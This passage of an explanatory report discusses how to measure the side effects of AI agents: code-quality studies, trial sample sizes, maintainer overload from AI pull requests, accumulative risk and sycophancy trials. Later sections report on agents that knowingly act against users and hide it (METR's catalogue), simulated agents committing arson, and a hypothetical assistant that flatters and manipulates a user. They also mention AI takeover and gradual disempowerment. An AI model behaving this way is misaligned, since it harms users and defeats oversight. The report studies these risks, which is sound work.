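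*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) reports that the rate of structural flaws in 151 Java projects fell after they adopted agents, although the number of flaws hardly changed. Flaws per 1,000 lines fell by 6.7 per cent because the amount of code grew by 12.8 per cent.

Dividing by size also affects Kraishan's figures. Claude Code had the lowest burden, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request also changed far more lines, 495 compared with 52. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 2.5 later commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, so most of the apparent tenfold advantage comes from the size of the changes.

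Growth in the amount of code probably explains only part of the rise in complexity. He and colleagues attribute much of the increase in warnings to this growth. In a separate model that accounted for code size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted for lines of code and still found large increases.

The choice of outcome can change the result of a comparison, even for the same lines of code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in 182 projects over about a year. Developers and agents changed or deleted agents' lines about as often as people's lines, but they corrected agents' lines at a 49 per cent higher rate (95 per cent interval, 5 to 112 per cent). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of people's. A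 count of all later edits mixes these repairs with new features and tidying, so it can hide the difference.

Comparing changes within one project also misses any harm an agent does to other people's work. If an agent makes a program harder to understand, the next human developer may make more mistakes in it, which would raise the human error rate along with the agent's. Xia and Miller found signs of this. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit the following month was a correction were about 9 per cent higher. The link could have another cause, such as a busy period that produces both more agent code and more bugs.

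Finally, some of the disagreement comes from differences in statistical analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 2,802 pull requests in 88 ways. Devin's code needed changing sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared them across projects and treated every line as independent. Lines in one project often change together, and when the researchers allowed for this, the result held in only 3 of the 22. They also approximated Kraishan's design on their own data, and the differences between agents and people disappeared when they accounted for the project. The higher correction rate that Xia and Miller reported became lower with one method of labelling commits and stayed higher with another, though neither result was significant.

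For an office, the total is the right figure to compare with a limit, while the rate is more useful for deciding whether the agent or a person should do a given task.

### How many tasks a fair test needs

Suppose the company randomly gives 250 tasks a day to the agent and 250 to staff. Staff make a lasting error in 1.0 per cent of tasks, and the company wants to know if the agent's rate is as high as 1.2 per cent. This small difference would add 365 lasting errors over 182,500 tasks a year.

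The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.010 and 0.012, the formula gives about 42,700 tasks in each group, or 171 days.

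| Agent's error rate (staff: 1.0%) | Extra errors a year | Tasks in each group | Days at 250 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1,825 | 2,300 | 10 |
| 1.5% | 913 | 7,700 | 31 |
| 1.2% | 365 | 42,700 | 171 |
| 1.1% | 183 | 163,000 | 653 |

A test needs roughly four times as long to detect a difference half as large. A one-month trial can therefore rule out a disastrous agent but not one that leaves several hundred extra errors a year.

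If auditors look for errors by checking 10 tasks a day from each group, they will need almost 12 years to reach 42,700 tasks per group. A test of this size is practical only if a program can find most of the errors, for example by comparing copies of the data before and after each task. The auditors can then check samples from both groups to see whether the program misses more errors in one group than in the other.

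The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one bad script spoils many of them. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, treating 644,177 lines of code as independent made the intervals about 50 times too narrow.

The same problem arises when the company assigns whole teams instead of tasks. Suppose teams' true error rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points because some teams have harder customers. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between the groups would then take at least 36 teams in each group, however many tasks each team did. Collecting data for more days gives a more precise estimate of each team's error rate, but doesn't correct for one group getting teams with lower error rates by chance.

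Measuring every team before deploying the agent reduces this problem. If a team has always made more errors than the others, subtracting its earlier rate removes that difference, so the company can manage with fewer teams. This is a good reason to use difference-in-differences even when the company draws lots to decide which teams get the agent.

### When both groups share files

Randomly assigning individual tasks to the agent or to people gives the largest sample, but it only works well if the two groups don't affect each other. Groups that share a ledger do. For example, the agent may leave a duplicate supplier record, and if a clerk in the comparison group posts an invoice to the wrong copy the next day, the mistake is counted as a human error.

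Suppose the agent makes errors in 1.2 per cent of tasks. Staff working on their own would make them in 1.0 per cent, but working in the agent's files raises their rate to 1.1 per cent. The test then shows a difference of 0.1 points, half the true one, and needs about 714 days to detect it. The company might conclude that the agent is almost as good as its staff, when the agent has made the staff less accurate. Staff can also affect the agent's results. If they quietly correct its entries, the agent looks better than it is and the staff look slow.

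Separate files prevent this. The company can assign whole branches, or at least whole supplier accounts, and leave out accounts that both groups need to use. This leaves fewer independent units. With few branches, a sensible compromise is to randomise tasks in some branches and keep the agent out of others entirely. Comparing staff in the two kinds of branch shows how much the agent affects their work.

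Hidden use of AI in the comparison group causes a similar error. Larsen and Moghaddam use a simple correction:

true effect ≈ observed effect / (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of the comparison group that secretly uses the tool. If the observed effect is 1.5 errors per 1,000 entries and a fifth of the staff without the office agent paste their work into another one, the corrected effect is 1.5 / 0.8, or about 1.9. The correction assumes that hidden use has the same effect as official use. It doesn't work for shared files, where the agent may slightly affect everyone in the comparison group.

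Sometimes a comparison group without AI no longer exists. He et al. found signs that 382 of their 806 Cursor projects might also be using other AI tools. They describe their result as the effect of adding Cursor to developers' usual practice, since they can't tell from their data what would happen with no AI at all. A company whose staff all use chatbots has the same problem, and should record which AI tools its comparison group uses.

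### Early signs of late harm

Few companies will wait months for payment disputes to appear before deciding whether to keep an agent. They can instead measure something that appears sooner, such as duplicate contacts or entries that fail a next-day check. This helps only if the agent affects the early indicator in the same way as it affects the later harm.

Very short tests can miss an effect. According to Rahman and colleagues, the earlier study *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that developers changed lines of code written by agents and by people at almost the same rate in the first 14 days after merging. Over the whole period of at least five months, they changed agents' lines at a 17 per cent lower rate than people's. This delayed difference favoured the agents, but a two-week test would also have missed a harmful one.

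A plausible indicator may also predict little. He and colleagues found that higher complexity and more warnings led to less new code the following month, which supports using both as early signs of a slowdown. In the laboratory, however, structural erosion, a related measure, hardly predicted whether an agent would pass its next test. Neither result shows that complexity predicts serious faults a year later.

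An indicator that predicts harm well when people do the work can be misleading once an agent is involved. For example, duplicate contacts may have reliably predicted misdirected invoices when people kept the list. If the company then tells the agent to remove duplicates, their number will fall. But if the agent deletes delivery notes while merging entries, suppliers will receive more wrong deliveries even though the indicator has improved.

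Introducing the agent to teams in stages lets the company test whether its early indicators predict later problems. Suppose the first teams have 20 per cent more failed next-day checks than the teams still waiting. Six months later, the company can see whether those first teams also have more payment disputes than a team that still has no agent. If they do, the company has some reason to trust the next-day check for later teams. If they don't, the check may be picking up errors that staff correct before they lead to disputes.

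## Adding up effects across many users and operators

A company can limit its agent's side effects on its own ledger and contact list. But agents also use resources that many companies share, such as a supplier's help desk or the volunteers who maintain a free software library. Their combined use can do serious harm even when every company stays within a sensible limit.

### One request a month

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a software library that thousands of companies use. Together they can spend 100 hours a month reviewing pull requests, and each review takes 15 minutes, so they can handle 400. People send them 250. Then 1,000 companies deploy coding agents, and each company allows its agent one pull request a month to any one project. (The figures for this library are illustrative.)

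Each agent takes up 15 minutes of volunteer time a month and may well fix a real bug. Together, the agents require 250 hours of review a month. The volunteers now receive 1,250 requests a month, and their backlog grows by 850 a month, exceeding 10,000 after a year.

No company would discover this by examining its own agent. If one company withdrew its agent, the backlog would grow by 849 a month instead of 850. Comparing companies with and without agents wouldn't help either, because everyone waits in the same queue.

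The volunteers can handle 150 extra requests a month. If 1,000 companies shared that capacity equally, each could send one request about every seven months. With 2,000 companies, each could send one about every 13 months. A company therefore can't work out a safe limit for its own agent unless it knows how much capacity is left and how many other companies are using it.

Something similar is already happening to real projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests that maintainers marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. It found 1,786, from 1,074 accounts. The median account opened only one, but a single project received 454 and another received 291. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026.

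These counts depend on maintainers' habits. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any marked requests, and many others may close requests involving AI without marking them. Some maintainers judged by intuition, so a few of the marked requests may not have involved AI.

Better agents would reduce the slop but might not reduce the workload. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) reports that made-up security reports to the software project curl had largely disappeared by October 2026, while accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in large numbers. Different people running the same AI tools also reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list. If 40 agents report one bug to the library in the example, the first report is useful and the other 39 take up almost ten hours of the volunteers' time.

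Limits on each sender help only when a few senders cause most of the trouble. In June 2026, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, began letting projects cap the number of pull requests an outside user can have open at once. Requests from a user's agent count towards the cap. But 1,000 users with a cap of one can still have 1,000 requests open. GitHub acknowledges in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a cap in one project does not stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day. In January 2026 curl ended its payments for security reports, which removed the financial incentive for all senders.

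### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some philosophers think that harms of this kind could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, which results from many individually minor emissions.

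Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. The scenario illustrates a possible mechanism but gives no estimate of how likely it is. She also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds are, so nobody could yet use the idea to set a limit.

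In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes things worse. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. He thinks people would notice the trend, disagree about it and organise, which could slow or reverse it.

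The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account their resistance leads governments to increase it. But the software projects support Jedlička's general point, since curl and GitHub changed their rules when the volume became unbearable. They could do so because maintainers felt the burden directly and had the power to refuse work. Correction is less likely when a harm is hard to notice or the people who notice it have no such power.

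Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examines what accumulative risk means for the precautionary principle, the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Each decision to deploy another AI system may add too little risk to trigger the rule, even if all the decisions together would. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the decisions separately or together, and politicians who think in the short term will probably judge them separately.

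Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose estimate of humanity's chances she was criticising, agree that this is a political problem. They reply that an ideal decision-maker would take into account that each year's development makes further development more likely. They add that the total must cross the threshold at some point, even if it is hard to tell when. That seems right in principle, but it helps in practice only if somebody measures the total.

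Vredenburgh also warns against waiting for an accident to prompt action. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system looked sound even as it became fragile. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test could be used for the software library. The library has no backlog with 250 requests a month and would have none with 390, but at 390, a test that added 50 more would show that it had almost no spare capacity.

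### Harm from everyday conversations

Unlike volunteers, who know they are overworked, people who ask an AI assistant for personal advice may not notice a slow change in their own judgement. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety work tends to neglect such changes because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. The paper gives three reasons: a gradual change leaves no striking event to report, it is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life, and measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline.

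The main example combines sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), privacy loss and manipulation. A user keeps discussing a conflict with someone close to them. The assistant agrees each time, so the user comes back and reveals more. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they reveal the user's insecurities. The user loses privacy if the company keeps or reuses this information in ways they never agreed to. The assistant manipulates the user if it then exploits those insecurities to steer them towards a hidden goal. A reviewer who checks each reply separately could approve all of them and miss the pattern.

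Li and colleagues state that existing studies do not establish this whole chain. They also stress that repeated use isn't harmful in itself, since repetition can help people learn and an assistant may relieve loneliness. They conclude only that a sample of acceptable answers doesn't show that an assistant is safe to use for months. They argue that this area is neglected but don't measure how researchers or companies divide their effort.

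### What trials and transcripts have measured

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a slow effect on users. In its longest study, 1,364 Americans were randomly assigned to four groups for three weeks. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. The fourth group used no AI.

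People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They also became somewhat more inclined to take personal questions to the AI rather than to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before.

These effects are small, and they are differences between two styles of AI, so they don't show what happens to people who start using an assistant. The researchers also chose situations in which uncritical agreement could do damage, which made an effect more likely. Nobody knows how the effect develops after three weeks, a question Ibrahim and colleagues leave open. If satisfaction fell by another 0.19 points every three weeks, the gap would exceed 3 points within a year, but if it levelled off, the gap would stay barely noticeable.

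Other trials have run for about as long. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) ran for three weeks and notes that earlier trials lasted three to five. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. Li and colleagues report that the paper's updated version found no significant effects of the assigned chatbot type or conversation type. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

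*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a design that is useful for detecting accumulation. One group of 2,028 people had 21 sessions with an AI over four weeks, while a separate group of 1,506 had one session and answered questions a month later. Comparing the groups helps separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of a single one. The same design could run for a year, though more people would drop out.

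Records of real use cover far more people but contain less information about each of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

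The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusion that someone was persecuting them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher, because people who later regret following the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

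Rates this low are sensitive to errors in the ratings. If the method wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the reported figure. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but the model could still have confused "moderate" with "severe".

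The more serious gap for measuring accumulation is that privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't tell which conversations involved the same person. Over a year, 76,000 conversations a day come to about 28 million. These could involve 28 million people once each or the same 76,000 people every day, which would probably be much worse for those people.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. They don't attribute the rise to any cause, because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

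### Why incident catalogues miss this harm

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but a catalogue of incidents can only list events that somebody can describe individually. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it hid, and warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

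This is a sensible way to study agents that disobey. But the 1,000 agents in the software library example did what their users wanted, openly and within their limits, so none of their requests would qualify, even if every company reported fully.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a broader monitor based on news articles. One entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, covers the simulated towns that Akkil and colleagues ran for 15 days. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the experiment as an incident because the agents' actions led directly to harm, although the fires and thefts were only simulated. The experiment had a definite time, a known cause and press coverage.

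The library's backlog has no such date, and its cause is hard to state. Investigators often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The answer is yes for each of the 1,000 companies taken alone, so by this test none of them caused the backlog. A newspaper might report the day the volunteers gave up, and the monitor could then list it, but the entry would come after the damage, and the event listed would be the volunteers' decision.

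Tracking slow harm requires repeated measurements of the same group, rather than a list of separate incidents. Someone could publish the median wait for a first review in the same 500 software projects every quarter, or ask the same panel of chatbot users the same questions every six months. Either series could show conditions worsening while there was still time to act, though neither would identify the cause.

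### Who should measure the total

Nobody now has all the data needed to produce such records:

| Who | What they can measure | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Use of their own models by all their customers | Other developers' models, and most of what happens after a conversation |
| Platforms such as GitHub | Requests to every project on the platform, whichever model wrote them | Requests sent elsewhere, undisclosed use of AI, and the hours reviewers spend |
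| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand from several companies | Anything the companies don't record |
| People affected | Their own time and experience | Who caused the change, and whether others have the same problem |

For the software library, the platform is the best place to start measuring because it can count requests without knowing which are from AI. Contributors disclosed AI use in only 14 per cent of the marked requests that Raskin and colleagues studied. The maintainers would have to supply review times. Baltes and colleagues suggest that software foundations could collect such measurements across projects, but many rely on donations and would need funding to do this.

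People's own reports are a less reliable measure of harm when the harm is pleasant. In the Claude study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer that relies on complaints to find such harms may therefore miss them, because most of the feedback may be positive.

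Pooling data raises a privacy problem, because following a person's conversations for months could reveal more about them than any single transcript. Li and colleagues warn against using the search for slow harm to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent, limited retention and collecting as little as possible. A panel of volunteers who agree to have their conversations linked would address much of this concern. Volunteers may differ from other users, so researchers should check the panel against anonymous totals.

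Companies could also object that their figures would show competitors how many customers they have, or give evidence to people who want to sue them. A developer that publishes its rate of harmful conversations may look worse than one that never measured it. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by requiring the same measurement from every developer. An independent body can protect the individual figures by publishing only the sum, if enough companies take part. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the sum and learn the other's.

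Once there is a total, someone has to decide how much of it each party may use. The court in *Yahey* found that officials could see damage accumulating but had no power to refuse a permit because of it. If the library's volunteers asked the platform to stop accepting requests after 400 a month, many of the 250 requests from people would be shut out, because agents can send theirs within seconds of the month beginning. The volunteers could instead reserve 250 places for people and let the agents' operators draw lots for the other 150, but they would need a way to tell which requests came from agents.
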